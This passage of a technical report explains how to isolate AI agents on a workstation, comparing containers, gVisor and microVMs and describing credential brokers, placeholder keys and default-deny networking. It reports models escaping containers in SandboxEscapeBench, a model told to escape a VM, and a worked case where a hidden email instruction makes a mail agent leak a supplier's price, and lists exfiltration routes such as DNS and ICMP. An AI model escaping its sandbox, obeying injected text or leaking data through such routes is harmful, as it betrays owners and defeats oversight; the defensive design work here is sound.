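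A separate kernel also limits the damage from accidents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. While looking for some text, one agent searched every file on its system, including the special files that expose information about the kernel, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In a microVM, such a crash ends only one agent's session. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger QEMU virtual machines, which protects the physical server but lets one crash end every container in the same virtual machine.

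### Start-up and speed

*Tracekit Box* reports that Firecracker boots in a few hundred milliseconds at most. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that the host can't copy a running process to create a microVM, as it could with a container, because every microVM needs its own KVM objects, virtual processors, network interfaces and disks. Platforms therefore often restore a microVM from a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory. *Nanvix* (2026) reports that its own very small virtual machines start in a few milliseconds, about ten times faster than restoring a microVM this way.

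Whether start-up time matters depends on how long the sandbox lasts. Half of the microVMs that Huang and colleagues sampled lasted longer than 15.5 minutes, and a 200 ms start-up is about 0.02% of that time. But if the owner started a new microVM for every tool call, a 50 ms Python command would take 250 ms.

gVisor's costs come later, while the agent works. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company and says that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new TCP connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. The model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to answer, so even the worst combination lengthens a request by only 1%. However, Maiti gives no hardware or measuring method, and the paper calls the gVisor set-up the "current migration target", so the figures may not come from the agents in production. Maiti is vice-president of trust at the healthcare company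 Commure and founder of nFactor Technologies.

For the coding agent on the workstation, the file overhead would matter more than the network overhead. If the agent installs 200 packages and opens a new connection for each in turn, gVisor adds 0.4 to 1 second. A test suite that spends a minute reading files would take 12 to 24 seconds longer.

Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 study in which system calls under gVisor were 2 to 11 times slower than normal. gVisor has since adopted a faster method of intercepting calls. If a build spends 5% of its time on system calls, making them twice as slow lengthens the build by 5%, and making them 11 times slower lengthens it by 50%. A program that mainly computes would hardly slow down in either case.

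A microVM has an advantage when an agent reads the same files repeatedly, because the guest kernel caches them in its own memory. gVisor leaves more of this caching to the host, which its developers say saves memory but can reduce speed.

### Memory for 3 agents and for 30

A container needs little memory beyond what its programs use. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured about 50 MB per idle container and 200 MB at peak, for agents doing general tasks. It ran up to 512 containers on an Nvidia DGX server, where they used about 5% of the 2 TB of memory.

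MicroVMs use more memory, partly because of their extra kernels, but Huang and colleagues found two larger causes. The host and the guest can each keep a copy of the same disk data in memory. Also, when a program inside a guest finishes, its memory stays with the guest unless the guest reports it as free. If the coding agent needs 20 GB for one build in the morning, its microVM may still hold most of that in the afternoon.

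DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. One unit of its platform has nearly 160 servers with about 250 TB of memory, or roughly 1.56 TB per server. At those densities, this works out to about 0.49 GB per container or 1.95 GB per microVM.

| Basis | Per agent | 3 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light container, idle | 0.05 GB | 0.15 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Light container, peak | 0.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 6 GB |
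| Container at DeepSeek's density | 0.49 GB | 1.5 GB | 15 GB |
| MicroVM at DeepSeek's density | 1.95 GB | 5.9 GB | 59 GB |

The DeepSeek rows show how much memory was available to each sandbox, not how much it used. The company also gives its microVMs different work, such as security tasks and operating a desktop, so isolation accounts for only part of the fourfold difference.

Even so, the table is useful for planning. Three microVMs fit easily on the 64 GB workstation, where the earlier limits set aside 48 GB for the agents. Thirty microVMs would not fit at DeepSeek's density, but thirty containers would. A large build can affect memory use more than the choice between microVMs and containers, since the coding agent alone may use 24 GB.

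Some of the extra memory use is avoidable. Huang and colleagues ran real agent-training tasks in Firecracker on servers with two 96-core AMD EPYC 9655 processors and 1.5 TB of memory. Peak memory use fell by 40.2% when all the microVMs on a server shared one copy of the disk data. Peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%, so sharing suits machines with spare processor time.

### The four options compared

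A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, often with a display and sound, and can run Windows or Android as well as Linux. People usually run one with QEMU or a desktop product such as Parallels.

| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted to protect the host | The host's kernel, through every call the filter permits, and the runtime | The Sentry, the Gofer, and the host's kernel through a short list of calls | KVM, a small monitor and the host's kernel | KVM, a large monitor with many devices and the host's kernel |
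| Start-up | Fastest | Close to a container, since no machine boots | Up to a few hundred milliseconds, less from a snapshot | Usually many seconds |
| Memory per agent | The agent's own programs | Adds the Sentry and the Gofer | Adds a guest kernel, duplicate disk data and memory not handed back | Adds a complete operating system |
| Files and network | Close to normal speed | Slower file access and new connections | Fast for files in the guest's memory, slower when a request leaves the guest | Much the same as a microVM |
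| Compatibility | Most Linux programs | Linux programs that need only the features gVisor has rewritten | Nearly all Linux programs, including a container engine | Other operating systems and graphical programs |

### A microVM for coding agents on a Mac

macOS has no Linux kernel, so tools such as Docker Desktop run Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine. That protects the Mac, but all the containers in the virtual machine share its kernel. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, describes a tool that starts a new microVM for each session of a coding agent instead.

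SideKernel's monitor uses Apple's Virtualization framework, and the guest runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata project with an Ubuntu filesystem. A helper program inside the guest mounts the current folder from the Mac and communicates with the host over vsock. The agent's login details stay on the host, where a small proxy adds them to requests to the model.

Prasakis deliberately gave up some isolation for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the mounted folder. SideKernel also automatically makes every server the agent starts reachable from the Mac, so a hostile agent can expose a malicious service to the Mac. Network access is either fully open or limited to Anthropic's service.

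A survey of 80 people led to these choices. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in an isolated environment and 35 had never done so. The 33 current and former users of isolation complained most often about setting everything up again and about networking, with eight mentions each. Only four said isolation was slow. Prasakis recruited mainly through professional and university contacts and treats the results as informal. A third of the agent users worked in security.

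Prasakis then checked whether SideKernel and four similar products had a built-in way to do 23 things, such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The developer chose and ran the tests, which measured convenience. The paper reports no start-up times, memory use or speed. SideKernel has had no formal security review, so the case for its security rests on the general argument for microVMs and on Apple's framework.

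### What a count of vulnerabilities can show

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes running agents under a user-space kernel and checking their system calls against formally verified rules. It rates Docker's security as low and that of gVisor and Kata as high. In support, it counts 37 published vulnerabilities for Docker over the past ten years and one for gVisor. Five of the Docker vulnerabilities have a severity score above 9 out of 10.

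Docker appeared in 2013 and Google published gVisor in 2018, so Docker has had about five more years to accumulate vulnerability reports. Docker also has far more users, which attracts more researchers. Projects also differ in how readily they request a CVE number for a bug they have fixed.

The counts also cover different things. The Docker figure comes from a database page about the container engine and leaves out the Linux kernel, although Lu and colleagues attribute Docker's weakness to the kernel's flaws. Adding the kernel would raise the total by thousands. But gVisor also runs on the Linux kernel, and people often start it through Docker, so those users are also exposed to the engine's flaws. The paper gives no source for the single gVisor vulnerability.

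A low count can also omit problems that researchers have described elsewhere. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing rogue agents, cites *You Can Rand but You Can't Hide*, a security analysis of the network stack that gVisor shares with Google's Fuchsia operating system. That analysis found that outsiders could predict values in the stack's packet headers that should have been random. The flaw doesn't let an agent escape, but it shows that rewriting part of Linux can introduce new mistakes.

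*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor differently, without counting anything. It considers gVisor's isolation weaker than Kata's because the host still handles some system calls. The argument is reasonable, although a microVM's monitor makes host calls too. A better comparison would look at how much host code an agent can reach in each design and how thoroughly people have tested that code.

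### Who considers which boundary sufficient

Janet Kuo, who works on Kubernetes at Google, told a panel about agents that those that only summarise text or compute something may be fine in standard containers. She said agents that run generated code or shell commands, or use the network, need stricter isolation. Google sells cloud services based on both Kubernetes and gVisor. Superuser, the magazine of the foundation that hosts Kata Containers, reported her remarks in April 2026.

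*Sandlock* (2026) favours a shared kernel more strongly. It argues that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for a Python command that lasts 50 ms, and presents a tool that restricts single processes and aims to start them in under 10 ms. The argument about speed is convincing, but the tool still has the weakness of a shared kernel.

The other panel members wanted hardware virtualisation used more widely. Xu Wang of Ant Group, who founded Kata, said that nobody can vouch for code a model writes, so it belongs in a stronger sandbox. Zvonko Kaiser of Nvidia, who sits on Kata's architecture committee, would sandbox every workload its operator doesn't fully trust, even an agent that only summarises text. Both have a stake in Kata's adoption, and Nvidia also sells the hardware for such systems.

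Alex Zenla, co-founder of Edera, which sells a hypervisor, told LinuxInsider that agents can find the bugs they need to break out of a container. She cited SandboxEscapeBench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped in about half of the attempts. The models solved none of its kernel-level cases, so the result supports careful configuration more than it supports using a hypervisor.

More recent evidence raises doubts about virtual machines as well. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) concludes from tests with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf QEMU virtual machine is no longer enough to contain such a model, and that Firecracker is a much harder target. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and had early access to the model. It tested one developer's computer, using a model that was made for security work and told to escape, so the result is weak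 evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try. But it weakens the assumption that a virtual machine is safe regardless of which software implements it.

Anthropic, which sells agents, uses three boundaries. Code that Claude runs for claude.ai runs in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions on the user's machine, because developers need low latency and can judge many of the commands themselves. Cowork uses a virtual machine, because most of its users can't be expected to read shell commands.

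When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic says gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself.

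On the workstation, the coding agent most needs its own kernel because of the packages it runs. The research agent comes next if it opens pages in a full browser, which executes code from every site it visits. The mail agent has no shell or web access, so a well-configured container is defensible for it, provided that it doesn't open attachments in complicated programs. With only three agents, though, using a container for the mail agent would save about 1.5 GB of memory, a small benefit for leaving it on the host's kernel.

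## What does a broker do for agents that have no access of their own?

A container or a microVM protects the machine's other files from the mail agent, but the agent still has to read mail. Anyone with the mailbox password can read and delete everything in the mailbox and send mail from it, so the password shouldn't be in the sandbox.

Privilege separation splits a program into a part that handles hostile input without any privileges and a smaller part that holds the privileges and does little else. OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, has worked this way since 2002. On the workstation, the agent is the part exposed to hostile input. It has no key or device of its own, so it asks the broker, which holds the privileges, to act for it.

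Linux supports the same split for single system calls. A seccomp filter can pause a call and notify another process, which may then act in the caller's place. A manual page published by Arch Linux gives the example of a privileged process that mounts a file system for a container that lacks the right to mount it. The privileged process should work from its own copy of the request. If it approves the paused call and lets it continue, another thread in the container can change a file path in memory after the check. For the same reason, a broker should carry out an action itself instead of approving it and letting the agent do it.

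Keeping the keys outside also helps when another control fails. Under *Airlock*'s fallback guarantee, an agent that finds an unsupervised route to the network still can't use the owner's credentials.

### One request, from socket to log

Suppose the owner asks the mail agent to summarise a message from an accountant. The agent's mail tool sends the broker a request to read message 4182.

1. The request arrives on a socket that exists only in the mail agent's container, so the broker treats the mail agent as the sender, whatever the request itself contains.
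2. The broker compares the request with a fixed list of actions. It rejects unknown actions, extra fields and overlong values.
3. It looks up the owner's rules, which let the mail agent read up to 200 messages an hour from the inbox and none from the archive.
4. It writes a log entry with the time, the agent, the action and the message number.
5. It takes the mailbox token from its own storage and connects to the mail server named in its configuration. The agent can't choose the server, so it can't redirect the token.
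6. It fetches the message and filters it. It removes technical headers and remote images, and withholds the whole message if it finds a login code or a password-reset link.
7. It returns the remaining text to the agent and adds the outcome to the log, without the token or the text.

Many services let anyone who can read a mailbox set a new password. An agent with unfiltered access to a mailbox could therefore get into accounts whose credentials the broker never held. The filter will miss some password-reset messages, so the owner should have all such messages sent to an address that the agent cannot read.

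The broker should also replace error messages with short ones of its own. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that some software frameworks put the full request, including credentials, into their error objects. None of this filtering stops prompt injection, since the agent has to read the text of the message.

The broker writes the first log entry before it acts, so a crash leaves a record of an unfinished action. *Tracekit Box* describes a stricter system, Box, in which a separate program called the signer approves and signs each command, connection and file change before it happens. Box shuts down the agent's virtual machine if it can't save a required record. This prevents silent gaps in the log, but a logging fault then stops the agent's work.

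### How a broker identifies the agent

The broker can't verify which agent sent a request by reading a name in it, because the sender chooses that name. If all three agents used one socket and the broker trusted a field called "agent", a hostile package in the coding agent's container could set that field to "mail" and read the mailbox.

The broker has to identify the agent by something the agent can't change. On the workstation, the owner creates a separate socket for each agent and mounts it only in that agent's container. The coding agent can't connect to the mail agent's socket because its container has no path to it. As a second check, the broker can look at the user ID the kernel reports for the connecting process, which identifies the container if the containers' ID ranges don't overlap.

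Virtual machines can use separate virtual channels to communicate with the host. Firecracker presents each machine's vsock device as its own Unix socket on the host, so a host process can tell which machine is calling. A Box virtual machine has no network card, only three vsock ports. One carries commands from the host, one carries web requests to a proxy on the host, and one delivers the start-up settings and then closes.

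The owner could instead give each agent a secret token to include in its requests. A token is more secure than a name but less secure than a channel, because an injected instruction can cause an agent to reveal it, and anyone who copies it can pose as that agent.

Separate channels don't let the broker distinguish between programs in the same sandbox. Any package the coding agent installs can use the agent's socket, and so can any sub-agent it starts. A sub-agent that should have fewer rights needs its own sandbox and socket.

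OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source runtime for agents, tries to distinguish between programs. According to Nvidia, each network rule lists the programs that may use it. OpenShell records a program's SHA-256 hash, a kind of fingerprint, when it first sees the program run, and refuses access if the file later changes. This stops a hostile package from gaining access by replacing an approved program. However, a rule can also authorise a program because an approved program started it, and a rule for the Python interpreter covers every Python script.

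The interface for managing the broker needs protection too. Box accepts management commands from any process running under the daemon's user account. An agent that coordinates others and has a shell under that account could approve its own connections, so the documentation tells owners to run such an agent as a different user.

### Placeholders instead of keys

Mail needs only a few actions, so writing a separate operation for each is practical. The coding agent, however, runs many programs that read a key from an environment variable and send it themselves. Credential injection lets these programs run unchanged. The agent gets a placeholder, a worthless string in place of the key, and the broker replaces it with the real key only in requests to a named destination.

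In Box, the owner binds each secret to exact host names and to one header, a labelled line at the start of a web request. For example, the owner might bind a GitHub token to api.github.com and the Authorization header. Inside the virtual machine, the variable that would normally hold the token instead contains "tkbox_GH_" followed by 32 characters.

When a program sends this placeholder to api.github.com in the right header, the proxy on the host inserts the real token and records its use. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, it blocks the request. The proxy also removes the token, including encoded forms such as base64, from responses in case the site sends it back.

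Web traffic is normally encrypted from the program to the site, so the proxy has to decrypt it to swap the placeholder for the secret. Box creates a certificate authority for each virtual machine, which the programs inside trust, and restricts it to the hosts that have a secret. On other encrypted connections, the proxy can read only the host, the port and the server name by default. A placeholder can be sent over such a connection, but it's useless to whoever receives it.

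Keys can also enter a sandbox among the project's files. Box doesn't copy credential files, such as SSH keys, into the virtual machine. It also won't start if any file in the workspace contains the value of a bound secret.

Hiding a key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the GitHub token can delete repositories, the agent can delete them by sending the placeholder. Some services also issue new keys on request. The proxy has no record of a new key, so it wouldn't remove it from the response, and the agent would then have a real credential. The owner should use a token with as few rights as possible, and never one that can create new keys.

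### What Box's tests cover

*Tracekit Box* (Bravish Ghosh, Cygnux Labs) reports 13 end-to-end checks with real microVMs on a GitHub-hosted machine, all of which passed in a total of 28.5 seconds, including start-up. In one check, a test server received the real secret while the virtual machine held only a placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header.

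Each check covered only one representative case. For other cases, Ghosh used unit tests and 15 fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs. The fuzz tests found nine faults, all since fixed.

Nobody has yet put a capable agent in Box with instructions to escape, and the paper doesn't measure how much Box slows an agent down. The first release runs Firecracker without its jailer, a helper that confines the virtual machine monitor. In all the published runs, the signer used the same account as the rest of Box, so another process under that account could forge a record, although the agent couldn't.

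### OpenShell's four parts

OpenShell divides the broker's work among several components, which *Airlock* describes as follows:

| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Outside the sandboxes, one for many agents | Takes the owner's commands, policies and credentials, and starts a supervisor for each agent |
| Supervisor | Outside the sandbox, one per agent | Checks outgoing connections, adds credentials and opens the real connections |
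| Broker | Inside the sandbox, without privileges | Starts the agent, restricts its file access, and forwards its network calls to the supervisor |
| Compute driver | Outside the sandbox | Creates the sandbox and the supervisor separately, and blocks every other network route |

The word "broker" is misleading in OpenShell, where it means an unprivileged process that passes requests on. The supervisor decides whether to allow them, so it corresponds to the workstation's broker. Nvidia's own documentation calls the process in the sandbox the "sandbox runtime".

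If a hostile package took over this process, it could send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor would still check the destination and keep the keys. Rules based on the calling program might be less reliable. NVIDIA says the sandbox identifies that program, so a compromised sandbox process might be able to report the wrong one.

The compute driver prevents the agent from bypassing the supervisor. With Docker or Podman, it disables the container's network and leaves one private socket to the supervisor. A virtual machine gets no network device and uses vsock instead. Landlock rules also hide the private socket from the agent, so the agent has to go through the process that started it.

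NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an older design, in which the supervisor ran and received credentials inside each sandbox. An attacker who took over the sandbox's kernel or gained root in the sandbox could have reached both the supervisor and the credentials. Owners who follow older instructions should check which version they are using.

OpenShell also uses placeholders and replaces them only for the hosts, ports and paths that a credential's profile allows. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026), a marketing page for an earlier version, says each sandbox has its own credentials, which OpenShell purges when the owner deletes the sandbox.

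The owner can write rules about individual web requests, for example to let the mail agent read messages but not delete them. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell by default only logs requests that break such rules and still forwards them. The company recommends this mode for checking that the rules work, which is reasonable with a test mailbox. With a real mailbox, the agent could delete messages until the owner switches the setting to "enforce".

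### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it stored usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

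The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and the operating system had no way to determine which one applied to a particular file. A broker can have the same problem. Suppose it can read all three agents' folders, and the mail agent asks it to attach /srv/research/notes.txt to a draft. If the broker checks only that the mail agent may attach files, it will open the notes with its own rights and attach them.

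The broker could check each path against the mail agent's permissions, but every operation that accepts a path would need such a check. Paths are also hard to check correctly, because a link can lead elsewhere and a file can change after the broker checks the path but before it uses the file.

Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and give the right to use it. (The Linux capabilities that divide up root's powers are something else.) An open file descriptor works much like a capability. The mail agent opens the attachment itself and passes the descriptor to the broker through the socket. It can't do this with the research notes, which don't exist in its container. The broker no longer uses its own rights to find the file, so it needs no rule about paths.

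File descriptors can't cross a vsock connection, so an agent in a microVM has to send a file's contents or a text handle that the broker issued earlier. An injected instruction could make the agent reveal its handle, so the broker should accept each handle only on the channel of the agent it was issued to.

### A permitted action with the wrong purpose

Capabilities make clear whose authority the broker is using, but a permitted action can still do harm. Suppose the owner lets the mail agent send replies to approved recipients, including two suppliers competing for an order. Supplier A has quoted €48,000. Supplier B plans to quote €41,000, but first sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with any competing quotation. The agent's model follows the instruction, reads A's message and sends A's price to B.

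The broker has followed all its rules. The requests came through the mail socket, the agent is allowed to read the inbox, and B is an approved recipient. The token went only to the mail server, and the log is accurate. B then quotes €47,500, which is still the lower offer, and the owner pays €6,500 more than necessary.

None of the systems above is claimed to prevent this. *Airlock* excludes the intent behind permitted actions from its guarantees, and Ghosh writes that Box controls which hosts an agent can contact but not what the agent sends them. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more than the owner intended. It would not flag this case, because the owner meant to allow both actions.

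A broker can do somewhat better than the kernel because it handles both actions as mail operations. It could record which conversations the agent has read in a session and let the agent send replies only to people who took part in all of them. Any other reply would become a draft for the owner to approve. The reply to B would wait for approval because the agent had also read A's message.

This rule is inconvenient because the agent could hardly send anything after a morning of reading, so the owner would have to start a new session with an empty context for each conversation. The agent's stored notes could still carry A's price into the next session unless the owner also separated them. Approval helps only if the owner reads the drafts carefully, which becomes less likely as their number grows.

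### Passing a file from one agent to another

Agents sometimes need each other's results. For example, the coding agent might need the research agent's notes on a software library. A folder that both can write to would also let source code reach the research agent, which has internet access. The broker can instead copy individual files in permitted directions.

Qubes OS, a desktop operating system first released in 2012, offers an older model for such a broker. It runs applications in separate virtual machines, such as one for work and one for untrusted websites. These machines don't share a file system or clipboard. To send a file, a virtual machine requests a copying service from dom0, the administrative domain, and may name a target. Dom0 identifies the sender by the channel the request arrives on and applies the first matching rule in its policy. The rule can allow the transfer, deny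 it, or have dom0 prompt the user in a window that the virtual machines can't control. If no rule matches, dom0 denies the request.

On the workstation, similar rules might look like this:

| From | To | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Coding agent | Allow text files up to 1 MB | The coding agent needs the notes |
| Mail agent | Coding agent | Ask the owner | Attachments come from strangers |
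| Coding agent | Research agent | Deny | Source code could leave through the web |
| Any other agent | Any other agent | Deny | The owner hasn't approved it |

Once dom0 has approved a transfer, the file goes directly from one virtual machine to the other, so dom0 never has to interpret its contents. The workstation's broker should likewise copy the bytes without opening the file in any other program. It should also choose the new file's name, never overwrite an existing file, and never preserve links or execute permission. Even with these precautions, a text file can carry injected instructions to the coding agent.

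Files that return to the owner's repository need stricter checks, because programs on the host may run them. Box accepts changes only as a patch (a list of differences), and only after the virtual machine has stopped. The signer must approve every file before Box writes any. The owner must also explicitly consent to changes in files that can run automatically, such as build workflows. If writing fails partway through, Box reports which files it has changed but doesn't restore them.

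### When the broker itself fails

A broker is an attractive target because it collects credentials in one place and parses input from agents and outside servers. If it stops, every agent that depends on it stops too. It is also often newer and less tested than the software around it, as was the proxy that failed at Anthropic.

Six of the nine faults that fuzzing found in Box were in its proxy. The most serious could have sent a secret to the wrong website. A request inside an approved connection could name a second site in an unusual form that the proxy's check missed. The proxy would then add the real secret and forward the request. A server that relied on the second name could have passed the secret to that site, and only the approved site would have appeared in the log. Three other faults could have let a secret, or part of one, reach the agent in a response.

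Box had the same kind of problem elsewhere. Its patch parser could identify one file as the target of a patch when the version-control program Git would change another, and Box could identify one program in a command when the shell would run another. Any broker that checks text for another program to interpret faces this problem. Box now rejects the ambiguous forms that the tests found. A broker with its own mail operations can often avoid the problem by building each outgoing request from fields it has already checked.

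Giving each agent its own broker, with a separate account and sandbox, limits the damage from a flaw in any one broker. For example, a hostile message that exploits a flaw in the mail broker's parsing code would expose only the mailbox, while on a workstation with one shared broker it could also expose the coding agent's repository token. Separate brokers also prevent a busy coding agent from using up the mail broker's connections.

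The disadvantages of separate brokers are mostly administrative. The owner has more rules to keep consistent and more processes to monitor. If all the brokers run the same program, they also have the same flaws, so separation reduces the damage from an attack more than the chance of one. Rules that involve two agents, such as those for copying files between them, still need a shared component.

OpenShell and Box combine the two approaches. OpenShell gives each agent its own supervisor, but one gateway manages them all. Box gives each virtual machine its own proxy, but a single daemon serves all the machines and parses much of what they send, so Box provides weaker separation than fully independent brokers would.

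On the workstation, the broker is best built as several small processes. One holds the mailbox token and serves the mail agent, and another holds the repository token and serves the coding agent. The research agent needs no credentials, only a filtered route to the web. A third process copies files between agents and has neither credentials nor internet access. All three processes send their records to a separate log process that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, so an attacker who takes over one of the three can't erase the record of its earlier actions.

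## How does default-deny networking limit what an agent can reach?

The broker controls what happens to the owner's accounts, but an agent with an ordinary internet connection can bypass the broker and send a file to a stranger. The owner therefore also has to control egress, the traffic that leaves an agent's environment. The usual way is default-deny, a set of rules that blocks all traffic it does not explicitly permit. The easiest way to get the rules right is to start with no network at all.

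### Adding one destination to an empty network

If the coding agent's network namespace contains only its internal interface, the kernel has no route to any other address. Every attempt to connect outside therefore fails, regardless of the program or protocol. Because this doesn't depend on a list of firewall rules, a forgotten rule can't leave a connection open.

The agent now needs packages from registry.npmjs.org, the public JavaScript registry. The owner runs an egress proxy on the host. This program makes permitted connections for the agents.

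1. **Channel.** The owner mounts one of the proxy's sockets in the coding agent's container. As with the broker, the socket identifies the agent. A small forwarder in the container presents the socket as a local port, because package managers expect a proxy to have one.
2. **Name check.** The package manager asks the proxy for registry.npmjs.org on port 443. The proxy compares the name and port with the coding agent's list and refuses anything else before a single packet leaves the machine.
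3. **Name lookup.** The proxy asks the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. The agent has no DNS server of its own.
4. **Address check.** The proxy refuses addresses that belong to the machine itself, the office network or another reserved range. Whoever controls a domain decides which address its name leads to, so a permitted name could otherwise lead to the office file server.
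5. **Connection.** The proxy connects to the address that it has just checked. If it looked up the name again, it might get a different answer.
6. **Log.** The proxy records the time, the agent, the name, the address and the amount of data sent each way. It also records refusals.

If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection and nothing gets out unchecked.

### Proxy settings that a program can ignore

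Many sandboxes use a proxy but leave the direct route to the internet open. They put the proxy's address in environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY and rely on programs to read them. Blaxel, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, lists curl, pip, npm and git among the programs that do, and notes that some lower-level libraries have to be configured separately. Requests to the sandbox's own localhost, to private address ranges and to 169.254.169.254 always bypass Blaxel's proxy.

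A hostile package can ignore the variables and open its own connection. If the sandbox has a route out, that connection succeeds even if the site isn't on the permitted list. Blaxel therefore offers a separate firewall setting that forces traffic through the proxy.

With a transparent proxy, the network redirects every outgoing connection to the proxy, so programs need no proxy settings. But the proxy receives only the IP address that the program chose. It has to take the site's name from the unencrypted start of the connection, where the program can write any name. The proxy should therefore look up that name itself and connect to the address it finds.

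### Docker Sandboxes as a working example

Docker Sandboxes, which runs each coding agent in its own microVM, uses both methods. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, all outgoing TCP connections pass through a proxy on the host. (TCP carries most web, mail and remote-login traffic.) Programs configured to use a proxy connect through a forward proxy, which can also add credentials, and a transparent proxy intercepts all other TCP connections. Both proxies and the internal resolver that answers the sandbox's DNS queries apply the same policy.

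Docker blocks UDP, a protocol that DNS and some video and web traffic use, unless the owner turns on an experimental feature and adds rules for it. Docker also blocks ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, no policy rule can allow ICMP or a direct connection between two sandboxes.

Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets. "Open" permits everything. "Balanced" denies by default but permits a long list of model providers, package registries, code hosts and cloud services. "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the model provider, until the owner adds rules. The owner can run a command to test whether the current rules would permit a given site. According to Docker's *Policies*, a prohibition overrides a permission when both match, so the owner can block a site for one sandbox and leave it open to the others.

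The Balanced policy allows too much for the workstation's coding agent. It includes *.googleapis.com, which Docker warns covers many services besides AI. Since version 0.35.0 it has also included *.blob.core.windows.net, where Microsoft's cloud customers store files. Anybody can open an account there, so the policy would let a hostile package upload the source code to its author's storage.

Locked Down is a better start, even though it means more work in the first week. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* similarly recommends starting with a default-deny profile, looking in the log for blocked sites and permitting those the project needs. Developers have to check each site before permitting it, because the log also includes any that a hostile package tried to contact.

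Docker's *Network policies* can mislead readers because it covers an earlier version, which by default permitted everything except local and private addresses. It calls this "allowlist mode", although the term normally means blocking everything that isn't listed. To save time, that version also skipped the address check for explicitly permitted domain names, so whoever controlled such a name could have pointed it at a machine on the office network.

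### Traffic that web rules miss

An agent that has only a socket to the proxy can't use any of the paths below. They become available once the owner gives the agent a network interface.

A DNS lookup can leak data even if no connection follows, which people often overlook. The lookup sends the requested name to the server responsible for its domain, and an attacker can run that server. A single name can hold a 32-byte key written as 52 letters and digits.

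From version 0.13.0 until 0.33.0, Docker Sandboxes applied its list of permitted sites to web traffic, but its DNS server passed every query on to the host (MITRE, *CVE-2026-12039*, 2026). The cloud company Vercel avoids this problem in the strictest mode of its sandboxes, which blocks DNS along with all other network traffic.

The block on ICMP had a separate flaw. Docker Sandboxes applied the block when it created a sandbox's network, but not when the Docker daemon restarted and rebuilt the network from disk, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026). A sandbox that survived the restart could then probe other machines and send data out in ICMP packets. Version 0.33.0 fixed this too. A single test on a new sandbox would have missed the flaw, so the tests should run again after each restart and update.

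HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, runs over UDP, so it bypasses the proxy if the firewall redirects only TCP. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, can also be overlooked, because Linux administrators traditionally write separate firewall rules for IPv4 and IPv6, and the rules for one don't apply to the other. Docker's earlier list of blocked ranges covered both IPv4 and IPv6.

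On a rented cloud server, a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 provides information about the server to any program that queries it, often including temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. The office workstation has no such service, but a cloud server running the same three agents would. The rules should block the whole 169.254.0.0/16 range. They should also block the private IPv6 ranges, because Amazon offers the service over IPv6 too.

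### Services on the same machine

Separate network namespaces keep the agents from reaching servers on the host's localhost. Developers often want an agent to reach one of these servers, such as a test database, and Docker provides the name host.docker.internal for this. In Docker Sandboxes, the proxy translates that name to the host's localhost. According to Docker's *Develop and test locally*, the owner must first permit the exact port.

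Each such port needs review because the server behind it may have no password and may contain security flaws. In April 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in its local model server that let a container run code on the host.

Without this feature, a container on Linux reaches the host through a gateway address, so it can't connect to a server that listens only on localhost. Making the server listen on all addresses is a quick fix, but it usually also exposes the server to every other container and to the office network.

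Publishing a port lets connections into a container. If the coding agent starts a web server and the owner wants to see it in a browser, the owner publishes the server's port, and the host forwards connections to it. Ordinary Docker containers publish on all of the host's addresses by default, while Docker Sandboxes publishes only on localhost, so other machines on the office network can't connect. However, if the research agent's rules permit the same port on localhost, the two agents have a direct path between them, even though neither rule mentions the other agent.

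The owner should also list the open ports after a restart. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's page of vulnerability reports, describes a flaw that could republish a port the owner had removed (CVE-2026-126330). Version 0.53.0 fixed it.

Ordinary Docker containers started without network options all join the default bridge, a virtual switch inside the host. They can reach the internet through the host and connect to one another's ports, published or not. Version 28 of Docker's engine prevents machines on the local network from reaching containers by accident (Docker, 2025), but containers on the bridge can still reach each other. An owner who uses ordinary containers should give each agent either a separate network with no outside connection, or no network and a socket to communicate through.

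### How many links the owner has to justify

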